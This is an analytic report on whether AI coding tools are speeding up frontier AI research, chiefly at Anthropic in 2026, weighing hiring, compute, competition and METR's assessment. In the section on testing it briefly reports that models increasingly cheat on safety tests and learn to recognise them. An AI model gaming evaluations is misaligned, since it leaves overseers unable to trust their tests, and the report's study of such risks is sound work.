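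Headcount figures are less certain. Using data from market research firms, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grew 2.4 times a year at Anthropic, 2 times at OpenAI and 1.4 times at DeepMind. In the same post, Epoch AI's staff counts give 3 for Anthropic and 1.7 for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, according to Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Hiring on this scale began long before coding agents. In 2023, Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

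With these rates and an uplift of 1 (no AI tools), Redwood's formula shows how quickly research input would have grown anyway.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, growth per year | 4× | 3× |
| Staff, growth per year | 2.4× to 3× | 1.7× to 2× |
| Research input after one year, no AI tools | 3.0× to 3.4× | 2.2× to 2.4× |
| The same, if hiring stopped | 1.9× | 1.6× |

The choice of exponents makes little difference because both inputs are growing quickly. The upper figure for Anthropic is 3.4, and it would be 3.7 with an exponent of 0.3 on labor or 3.3 with an exponent of 0.7. The data are rough, since compute spending includes the cost of serving customers, headcount includes sales staff, and chips get cheaper for the same performance. New hires also add less than the formula assumes, for the reason Trammell gives.

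Ordinary growth in staff and chips is better understood as sustaining progress than as accelerating it, because diminishing returns seem to have absorbed most of the extra input. If research speed rose in proportion to research input, a threefold rise in input would make Anthropic's overall progress 2.3 times as fast within a year, enough to cross its own doubling threshold even if AI wrote no code. No comparable speedup occurred in the years of rapid hiring and chip-buying before agents. The best public models improved at a steady 14 ECI points a year from September 2024 to the summer of 2026.

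The effect of AI tools has to be judged against that growth. Suppose over one year Anthropic's headcount grew by a factor of 2.4, its research compute grew by a factor of 4, and its uplift from AI tools rose from 1.5, as staff reported in August 2025, to 2.5, Kwa's central estimate for mid-2026.

| Input | Growth over the year | Logarithm × weight | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 2.4× | 0.88 × 0.55 = 0.48 | 35% |
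| Researcher uplift | 1.67× | 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28 | 20% |
| Research compute | 4× | 1.39 × 0.45 = 0.62 | 45% |
| Total | 4× | 1.39 | 100% |

AI tools would account for a fifth of the increase in research input, or a third if uplift had reached 4. But they could account for a larger share of the acceleration, because headcount and compute had been growing at similar rates for years, while a rapid rise in uplift is new.

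Staff and chips can accelerate progress only if their own growth speeds up, but a small increase is enough. Suppose a developer's headcount grows at a steady 2.4 times a year, while the growth of its computing power rises from threefold to fourfold a year. Once growth rates stabilize, its algorithms improve about 13% faster and its training runs grow 26% faster. With Greenblatt's two-thirds weighting, overall progress is 18% faster. AI tools would have the same effect at an uplift of 1.55, Redwood's estimate for the spring of 2026. To tell the two causes apart, an evaluator would need several years of figures for the developer's research and training compute, and the breakdown Anthropic has published covers one week.

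## Rival explanations and how to test them

Launches can get closer together without research getting faster. A developer can launch early in response to a competitor, sell several versions of one underlying model, split an upgrade into smaller releases, or spend less time on testing. Each of these leaves a different pattern in dates, prices and scores, so an analyst can check for these patterns before crediting AI-written code.

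### Launches timed against competitors

Segreto argues that any developer that slows its releases will lose paying customers within a quarter. That gives companies a reason to launch a finished model sooner, or to launch one that isn't quite finished, but it doesn't make their experiments run faster.

The clearest claim of this kind concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on March 5, 2026. *Multi-Model Month*, a post on the software company SoftwareSeni's blog, quotes Digital Applied's statement that the launch "triggered response releases" at Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers within three weeks. But the only Anthropic release Digital Applied counts for that quarter is Sonnet 4.6, which came out on February 17, 16 days before GPT-5.4. MiniMax's M2.7, released on March 18, fits the claim better. Even so, the seven developers Segreto tracks were together releasing a model about every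 eight days, so two or three launches would fall in any three-week period by chance.

A proper test would count competitors' launches in the three weeks after every major launch and compare the result with the average for all three-week periods. If companies are only bringing launches forward, each cluster should be followed by a period with fewer launches than usual. The dates when staff first got to use each model provide a further check. Frontier models take longer than three weeks to develop, so a competitor's launch can change when a company announces a model but should have little effect on those dates.

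### Bigger runs, reused models and smaller steps

A larger training run can produce a bigger gain in capability, and more chips can finish a run of a given size sooner. The usual sign of a larger model is a jump in scores together with a higher price, because larger models cost more to run. If the developer can't keep increasing the size that quickly, progress returns to its earlier rate. Researchers can control for this by comparing models of similar size, or by subtracting the gain that the extra training compute would normally bring.

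Post-training updates also shorten the intervals between launches, because a developer can pretrain one model and then launch several post-trained versions of it. Only the first launch has to wait for pretraining. Segreto's one-time switch from annual flagships to point releases is an example. An analyst could control for this by counting only launches that introduce a newly pretrained model. Developers often don't disclose whether a model is newly pretrained, but an unchanged price and an unchanged training data cut-off date are clues that it isn't.

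Heavier post-training can also speed up capability gains for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the faster growth continued after that, it would need another cause.

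Developers can also launch smaller improvements under new names. Anthropic's record-setting launches came twice as often after February 2025 as in the year before, but each brought about half the gain. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, controlled for this in May 2026 with a timeline of models that scored at least three points above their predecessors on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were still releasing such models at a faster and faster pace. Tunguz found no similar speedup in the industry's best score on the same index. Both findings can be right if Mollick compared each model with its own developer's earlier ones.

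If a release must show a minimum gain to count, and the analyst compares each model with the one just before it, a company that ships five two-point improvements may get no credit for a ten-point gain. Comparing each model with the last one that counted avoids this.

### Testing, staff and money

Less safety testing would shorten the time between a model becoming available internally and its launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often have to share one connection to a new model, with capped usage, and can't run thorough evaluations before deployment. This shows that testing time is short, but not that it has shrunk. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, which could make adequate testing take longer.

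Shortening the delay between internal release and launch can also save only a limited amount of time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after releasing it internally. A developer that cut such a delay to 14 days would shorten one interval between releases by 28 days. To shorten every later interval as well, it would have to keep cutting the delay, and it would soon have no testing time left. Developers could show whether they are shortening this delay by publishing the number of days between internal availability and launch for each model.

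More money and staff allow a company to run more projects at once. SwiftAlerts lists funding, better management and a decision to ship more often as alternatives to self-improving AI. It also cites June 2026 reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, had joined OpenAI and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Neither hire can explain a launch that same month, but a flow of talent to the leading companies would widen their lead over the rest whatever tools they used.

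Growth accounting controls for staff and chips, but AI tools may themselves lead a company to buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a developer whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In that case, holding research compute constant removes part of the tools' effect. But if the company would have bought the chips anyway, leaving compute out attributes the chips' effect to the tools. Order dates would help separate the two cases, since chips ordered before a company's coding agents were much use can't have been a response to them. Without order dates, an analyst should report the result both with and without the control for compute.

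In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasons that if capability isn't growing faster overall, AI tools can't be causing a speedup, so there is no speedup to attribute. This reasoning holds only if nothing else has slowed progress.

### When research speeds up and launches slow down

In early November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. By the end of that month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Someone looking only at launch dates would soon conclude that the company had slowed down.

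The pause came after months of public argument about the pace of development. When Anthropic published its measurements in September, it said it expected the numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow the frontier, as Amodei had asked. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement in which AI companies and their leaders say that society may need "the option to buy time" and describe intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. A call to slow down doesn't itself delay a launch, so an analyst should record the dates of decisions that could, such as a pause or a cancelled training run.

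An estimate of the average release interval should account for the current, unfinished interval. Suppose a developer has completed three intervals of 60 days and has now gone 90 days without a launch. The completed intervals average 60 days. If launches come at random with a steady underlying rate, the better estimate is the total time observed divided by the number of completed intervals, or (3 × 60 + 90)/3 = 90 days.

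That formula assumes the current wait is like the others. If the developer is holding back a finished model, the wait reflects a release decision and has little to do with engineering. An analyst interested in engineering speed should end the interval on the day staff got the model.

### Mollick's comparison between developers

On June 19, Mollick (2026) proposed comparing companies as a test. Developers whose AI can improve itself even slightly should release models, products and harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools) more and more often. Mollick thought only Anthropic and OpenAI showed this pattern. The next day, SwiftAlerts plotted five developers' releases and found the same pattern.

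This amounts to a difference-in-differences comparison, a method economists use when they can't run an experiment. The analyst measures how much the outcome changed in a group that received a treatment, then subtracts the change over the same period in a group that didn't. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as cheaper chips, cancels out. The treatment here would be AI that speeds up its own developer's research.

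SwiftAlerts' counts are detailed enough for a rough version of this test. The earlier period runs from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2025, and the later one covers the following year.

| | Releases a year, earlier period | Releases, later year | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.8 | 6 | +3.2 | 2.1× |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 5 | +2.6 | 2.1× |
| Google | 1.6 | 4 | +2.4 | 2.5× |
| Meta | 2.8 | 0 | −2.8 | 0 |
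| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 | 1.7× |

Anthropic and OpenAI gained 2.9 releases a year on average, and the other three gained 0.1. The difference of 2.8 looks like strong support for Mollick.

More than half of the difference comes from Meta. The company reorganised its AI work in the summer of 2025, after releasing Llama 4, and its release record over the following year reflects the reorganisation more than its coding tools. Excluding Meta lowers the difference to 1.3. Keeping Meta but counting Muse Spark, which SwiftAlerts missed, lowers it to 2.4.

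The choice between measuring absolute and proportional change matters even more. Relative to its earlier rate, Google sped up more than Anthropic or OpenAI did. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the treatment, but developers that start at different rates can't change by both the same amount and the same proportion. The data don't show which assumption is right. SwiftAlerts describes Google as nearly flat through 2025 and then sprinting in the second quarter of 2026. In January, Google would therefore have been a fairly good example of a company left behind, but it was a poor one by the time Mollick wrote.

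Five developers are also too few for the result to reach the conventional 5% significance level in a simple check. The check reassigns the treatment to every other pair of developers and counts how often the result is at least as large as it is for Anthropic and OpenAI. Five developers form only ten pairs, so even the top-ranked pair's result would occur by chance one time in ten, whatever the data. Anthropic and OpenAI rank first on absolute changes but only third on ratios. Seven developers would form 21 pairs, just enough for the top-ranked pair to pass.

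Even that check is too generous, because it assumes that Mollick picked the pair in advance. Mollick inferred which companies had self-improving AI from their faster releases, so comparing release speeds can hardly fail to support the claim. A fair test needs a measure of self-improving AI that doesn't depend on release speed, with a starting date for each company. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that AI leads would work, but a comparison needs the same measurement from the other developers.

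Companies in the comparison group have much of the same AI assistance. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their coding agents, and AI already generated half of the new code at Google, according to the figure Chan and colleagues cite. If every company has the tools, comparing companies measures only the advantage of having slightly better ones. The comparison could show no difference even if the tools had doubled every company's speed.

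The leading companies may be widening their lead in this respect. Willison (2026) quotes a complaint by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, that Anthropic uses its top model for its own frontier research and has said it will sabotage others who try to do the same. If so, treatment has differed between companies since Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in February 2026. But Mollick's post came less than four months later, and most of the models launched in between were already in development in February.

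Competition also distorts the result. If Google launches sooner because Anthropic did, the treatment has affected the comparison group and the measured difference will be too small. The result could also depend on which developers are in the comparison group. In Digital Applied's table of the five most frequent releasers in early 2026, three Chinese developers (Alibaba, Xiaomi and MiniMax) account for 12 of the 14 releases. The table shows how often developers release models, while Mollick's claim is about changes in that rate, and Digital Applied is a marketing agency with its own counting rule. Still, a claim that no other developer is speeding up should cover the ones that release most often.

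The pattern Mollick saw was real, at least in SwiftAlerts' list, but it is weak evidence about what caused it. The pattern would have looked much the same if Anthropic and OpenAI had simply decided to release models more often.

### Who gets the credit for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of disagreement about what caused a jump in capability. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its AECI scores, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marked the break.

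The top of that range shouldn't be taken literally. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes it to placing the break at Opus 4.6, the model immediately before Mythos Preview, so the later line is based on only two models. The post estimates a gain of about eight points, read off Anthropic's graph, in the 61 days between the two announcements. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. Using that date would raise the ratio to about ten, even though the model would be no better.

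The jump itself is harder to dismiss. Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a jump when it was new. This is a good safeguard because the newest model always has the least data. Anthropic also warned that the score for Mythos Preview had a wide margin of error, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

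Anthropic attributes the gains to human research. In interviews with the company, the people involved confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

Interviews can establish who had an idea, but the launch date also depends on how quickly the team could test it. If coding agents helped researchers finish their experiments a month sooner, AI would account for part of the early launch even though the idea was entirely human. Researchers might not mention this help because it was routine. On the other hand, METR's early-2025 trial found that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, so if researchers in the same position say it didn't speed them up,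 their answer deserves some weight.

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 AECI points above a trend rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. In August 2025 its staff reported being 1.5 times as productive with Claude. Under Redwood's formula, that makes overall progress about 1.17 times as fast, which would add 2.3 points over a full year. Even assuming a full year of that speedup, which is generous, this covers only 40% of the jump, and the trend already included some of AI's help. Unless AI supplied one unusually valuable discovery, most of the jump had another cause. According to Lorica, METR concluded in November that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when Anthropic would have been developing the model.

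Other explanations focus on model size and training compute. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, points out that Mythos Preview is larger than Opus, costs five times as much per token, and should therefore score above a trend based on smaller models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount that it can't sustain. Greenblatt guesses that training took about 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* replies that this is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict, though it could still have been a big increase for Anthropic.

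The next model, Opus 4.7, supports the size explanation. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored only about one point above the old trend. If Anthropic had found a method that improved models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the method came too late to use. But the size and human research explanations could both be right. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worked out how to train a model this large usefully, which would make the extra compute and the research parts of the same advance.

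The investor and writer Ramez Naam offered another explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. The conversion is shaky, because Naam had Claude do it and at least one older model's score doesn't match the public figure. Greenblatt also questioned whether the analysis means anything. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but would still compare Claude models with each other, because Mythos Preview should share the weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' scores on this index.

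Saying that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI doesn't explain how it did so. One possible explanation is that Anthropic copied methods OpenAI already used, which is easier than inventing them. In that case, the gains should have ended once Anthropic drew level. But the unreleased models in METR's later data kept improving at the faster pace, so neither catching up nor a single larger model can explain all the progress since.

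Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, also objects to Anthropic's argument that its measurement is retrospective. Anthropic had argued that even if AI had caused the jump, the older models that helped build Mythos Preview would be responsible, so the jump would not count against Mythos Preview. Greenblatt says this gets the reasoning backward. If weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more, so Anthropic should have been more worried about its new model. Greenblatt considers this a minor or moderate flaw, but it matters for any rule about AI-driven acceleration, because a developer could use the same argument after every release to avoid holding any new model responsible.

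METR found a related gap in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

### Designs that would separate the causes

The most convincing evidence would come from giving a new internal model to a random half of a company's research teams two weeks early and counting the planned experiments each group finishes. Competition, hiring and the company's stock of chips would affect both groups alike.

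The smallest effect that such a trial could detect depends on how much teams differ. Suppose there are 40 teams and their output typically varies by 40% around the average. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 20 is then 0.4 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 13%. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a real gain must be about 2.8 times that, or 35%. If each team's earlier and later output have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for earlier output lowers the figure to 25%. The trial could then detect the kind of uplift that Anthropic's staff report, as long as the late teams don't get help from the early ones.

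Researchers have already used designs similar to this one. METR's trials randomly assigned AI to individual tasks, and Demirer and colleagues relied on differences in when programmers on GitHub adopted AI tools. But both measured programmers' output rather than the progress of a frontier developer's research.

Outages offer an easier test. The timing of an unexpected coding agent failure doesn't depend on which project is urgent or which team is most enthusiastic. A developer could use its existing logs to compare the work done during the outage with the same hours in other weeks. The comparison should include the following days, because people may put off coding and catch up later. An outage of a few hours would show how much daily coding depends on the tool but very little about research that takes months. The government's removal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a longer interruption.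 An analyst could compare outside companies that had switched to it at once with those that hadn't, but three days of use before the removal leaves little to compare.

The best approach for release cycles may be to compare the stages within each one. Coding agents should shorten the stages that involve a lot of programming and have little effect on the others. The rival causes would affect the stages differently.

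| Cause | Research and experiments | Pretraining | Post-training | From ready model to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted engineering | Shorter | Little change | Shorter | Little change |
| More chips | Shorter if experiments were queuing | Shorter for a model of the same size | Somewhat shorter | No change |
| Competition, or less testing | No change | No change | May end early | Shorter |
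| Reusing a pretrained model | No change | Missing | No change | No change |
| Withholding a finished model | No change | No change | No change | Longer |

Suppose one model takes 60 days of research, 60 of pretraining, 40 of post-training and 20 of testing, and its successor takes 40, 60, 25 and 20. Research and post-training, which involve the most programming, have gone from a total of 100 days to 65, while pretraining and testing have stayed at 80. Pretraining and testing can then serve as a comparison group with the same management, funding and competitors, since all four stages belong to one company. Mollick's claim about products allows a similar check, because building an app takes a lot of programming and no pretraining. If AI-written code is the cause, a company's products should speed up earlier and by more than its models.

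Agents can also help engineers keep a pretraining run going or build tests, which would shorten the comparison stages and hide part of the effect. The comparison is also less reliable because stages overlap and a developer may change the size of its models from one cycle to the next.

METR's work at Anthropic came closest to this comparison. METR says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, and Anthropic's analyses of the speedup from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. A developer could make a simpler version possible by publishing each model's launch date and the dates when its research, pretraining, post-training and testing began.

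## The assessment of Anthropic in 2026, step by step

METR's assessment of Anthropic followed most of the steps described so far, using internal data that outsiders rarely see. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can partly check the first figure, but the 80% figure depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Karthik Tadepalli has also argued that the 80% figure counts progress that came from extra chips as AI's contribution.

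### Access

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models, so it worked from Anthropic's records of how they performed.

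Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR relies on donations and took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

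It's hard to say which way these pressures would bias the result. Evidence of fast progress may please investors, but it also makes regulation more likely. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have set out to find one.

### Dating the models

METR placed models on its timeline by the date they became available internally, which let it include unreleased models. The choice of date can matter as much as an error in a score. dprkay gives the recent trend in METR's graph as about 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, the 42 days between Mythos Preview's internal release and its announcement correspond to about 3.3 points.

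### The acceleration in AECI scores

In METR's main analysis, scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the recent rate is 29 points a year, the earlier rate was about 15.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. I would therefore treat that range as the better guide to what the benchmarks can show. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

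Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. The index's difficulty rating for each benchmark depends on which models were tested on it, so adding models can change the distances between Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high, while the second would mean that the broader comparison may be misleading.

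The baseline could also exaggerate the change, because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025 and a normal pace afterwards would look fast by comparison. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which adds to the uncertainty.

The unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview as the whole explanation. But dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a smaller change in slope also fits quite well. In that version, progress after Mythos Preview is 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster period starts ten weeks later, to give staff time to put the model to use, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. These estimates come from one outsider and rest on a small number of points, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole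 pattern may be noise.

The headline estimate of "about twice" is a judgment based on the benchmarks and on evidence the public can't see. Most but not all of the team agreed with it. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz presents those numbers as a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to them. News reports that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as "a year earlier" are slightly inaccurate, because METR compared the latest year with the average over the 19 months before it.

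### What the estimate means in months

A ratio of 1.9 means that a gain in AECI that used to take 12 months now takes about 6.3 months (12/1.9). The conversions here are this report's own arithmetic, based on METR's figures.

To estimate how long the same gain would take without AI's contribution to the acceleration, the natural choice is to remove 80% of the logarithm of 1.9, because growth accounting adds logarithms. The remaining acceleration is 1.9^0.2 = 1.14, so the gain would take 12/1.14 = 10.6 months.

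| Estimate of the acceleration | Months for a gain that used to take 12 | Months without AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1×, lowest alternative | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| 1.4×, all developers' models | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| 1.5×, bottom of the interval | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| 1.9×, main analysis | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| 2.8×, top of the interval | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| 2.9×, highest alternative | 4.1 | 9.7 |

Under a simpler reading, removing 80% of the extra 0.9 leaves a ratio of 1.18, which gives 10.2 months. The choice of reading matters much less than the uncertainty about the acceleration.

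The last column has two problems. AI was already helping Anthropic's staff before October 2025, so removing it completely would probably slow progress by more than the table shows. Also, 1.9 is an average over a year, while METR's 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year was presumably lower than 80%.

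None of these figures is a release interval, which also depends on decisions such as Anthropic's pause on general releases.

### What Anthropic's staff said

The interviews suggest how faster coding could lead to faster research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. A survey about time saved could easily miss this benefit, because it comes from running more experiments rather than finishing the same ones sooner.

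By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a factor in the speedup, and one of them called it probably the biggest. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if hiring itself had sped up. Another researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Staff didn't agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

METR also had the results of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. In October 2026, respondents said on average that Anthropic's strongest internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold, compared with about 4-fold for Mythos Preview in the March poll. METR rightly treated the new polls as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see one another's emoji, so early votes may influence later ones, and the question was about speed at current work, which tends to overstate researcher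 uplift.

If 12 is taken literally as the researcher uplift, Redwood Research's formula implies overall progress would be almost three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR considers plausible. An uplift of only about 3.5 would be enough to produce AI's 80% share of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, finds the poll more believable. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If staff and experimental computing power matter about equally, the uplift has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9, and diminishing returns push it higher once the faster pace has lasted several months. Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly 10 and notes that this is close to the figure of 12 that staff reported.

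I don't find the match very convincing. Cotra describes the figure of 10 as very uncertain, and METR's earlier trial showed how far experienced developers can misjudge their speed. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's research compute didn't start growing faster. If research compute had risen by the same factor as the uplift, an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough to double progress at the start.

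### Training compute and research compute

METR said it was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It reached its 80% figure by weighing the remaining explanations, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Tadepalli objected on November 28 that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out research compute. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that companies also use computing power to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. A developer could greatly increase the computing power it uses for these purposes while keeping its final training runs on the old trend.

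Anthropic had a reason to do that. One interviewee told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. METR itself expected no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the following year. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his reply that Anthropic can simply supply more compute.

Tadepalli uses Redwood's weights, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If every extra chip costs the same, a company that balances costs and benefits will raise its research compute by K as well. Research then speeds up by

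K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a log scale, 55% of the gain comes directly from AI and 45% from the added compute. Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%. AI's share of the acceleration falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%, compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% is unexplained.

Tadepalli admits that the assumption of a constant price is probably false. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers, so each addition costs more than the last. The company would then add less compute, and a larger share of the credit would go to AI. The table shows how the shares change for an example uplift of 4.

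| Increase in research compute in response to a fourfold uplift | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 44% | 36% |
| 2× | 57% | 23% |
| 1.5× | 64% | 16% |
| None | 80% | 0% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount of compute doubles. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. This is the third row, where AI accounts for 80% of the gain that AI and compute produced together. Other causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, so AI's share of the whole is 64%. AI accounts for METR's full 80% of the acceleration only in the bottom row, unless METR meant to count the added compute as part of AI's effect.

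Tadepalli considers two more possible defences of METR's position. The first is that Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its chips, but he would be "shocked" if a frontier developer weren't constantly reconsidering how to allocate them. The second is that labor could matter far more than the formula assumes, with a weight of around 0.9. The available spending figures suggest otherwise, because developers seem to spend more on research compute than on staff. With a weight of one third on labor, which Ho and Whitfill favour, AI's share would drop to 27%.

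I think Tadepalli has found a gap in METR's public argument, but the 44% is a prediction of what a sensible company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured whether Anthropic did it. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, research has to go about twice as fast for AI and added compute together to produce 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Anthropic's research compute would therefore have to be about double its earlier trend.

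The spending trend in Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* can't settle this question, because it covers the whole period since 2023 and includes chips that serve customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check addressed a different question, but its data might have helped with this one.

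### Does compute bought because of AI count as AI's effect?

Tadepalli suggests a charitable reading, that METR may have counted it that way deliberately because the extra compute became worth having only when AI could use it. Both attributions can be right, because they answer different questions. If we accept his split, the time for a gain that used to take 12 months would be as follows.

| | Extra research compute | No extra research compute |
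|---|---|---|
| With AI's contribution | 6.3 months | 8.0 months |
| Without AI's contribution | 8.4 months | 10.6 months |

If coding agents had never become useful, Anthropic wouldn't have had the same reason to add the compute. The comparison for that scenario is therefore between 6.3 and 10.6 months, and AI gets credit for the full 80%. A regulator considering a limit on research compute should compare 6.3 with 8.0 months. Tadepalli favours such limits and argues that METR's attribution understates their usefulness.

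The narrower question in Anthropic's safety policy is whether automation, as opposed to headcount or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling. That wording seems to exclude the added computing power, which leaves 44%. I would still call that substantial, so Tadepalli's correction probably doesn't determine whether Anthropic has met this part of the test.

### What Anthropic had reported earlier

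Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of their sections. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed with Anthropic because of its own tests of the model and because there was no public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

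Anthropic planned to change the report in response, and METR published a second review to cover the expected changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's case rested on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. It does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic's statements about its own pace changed quickly over the rest of the year. In April, as Kwa notes, it estimated that overall progress was well short of double the old rate. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

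According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the public version gave readers little idea how close the company was to its own threshold.

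METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

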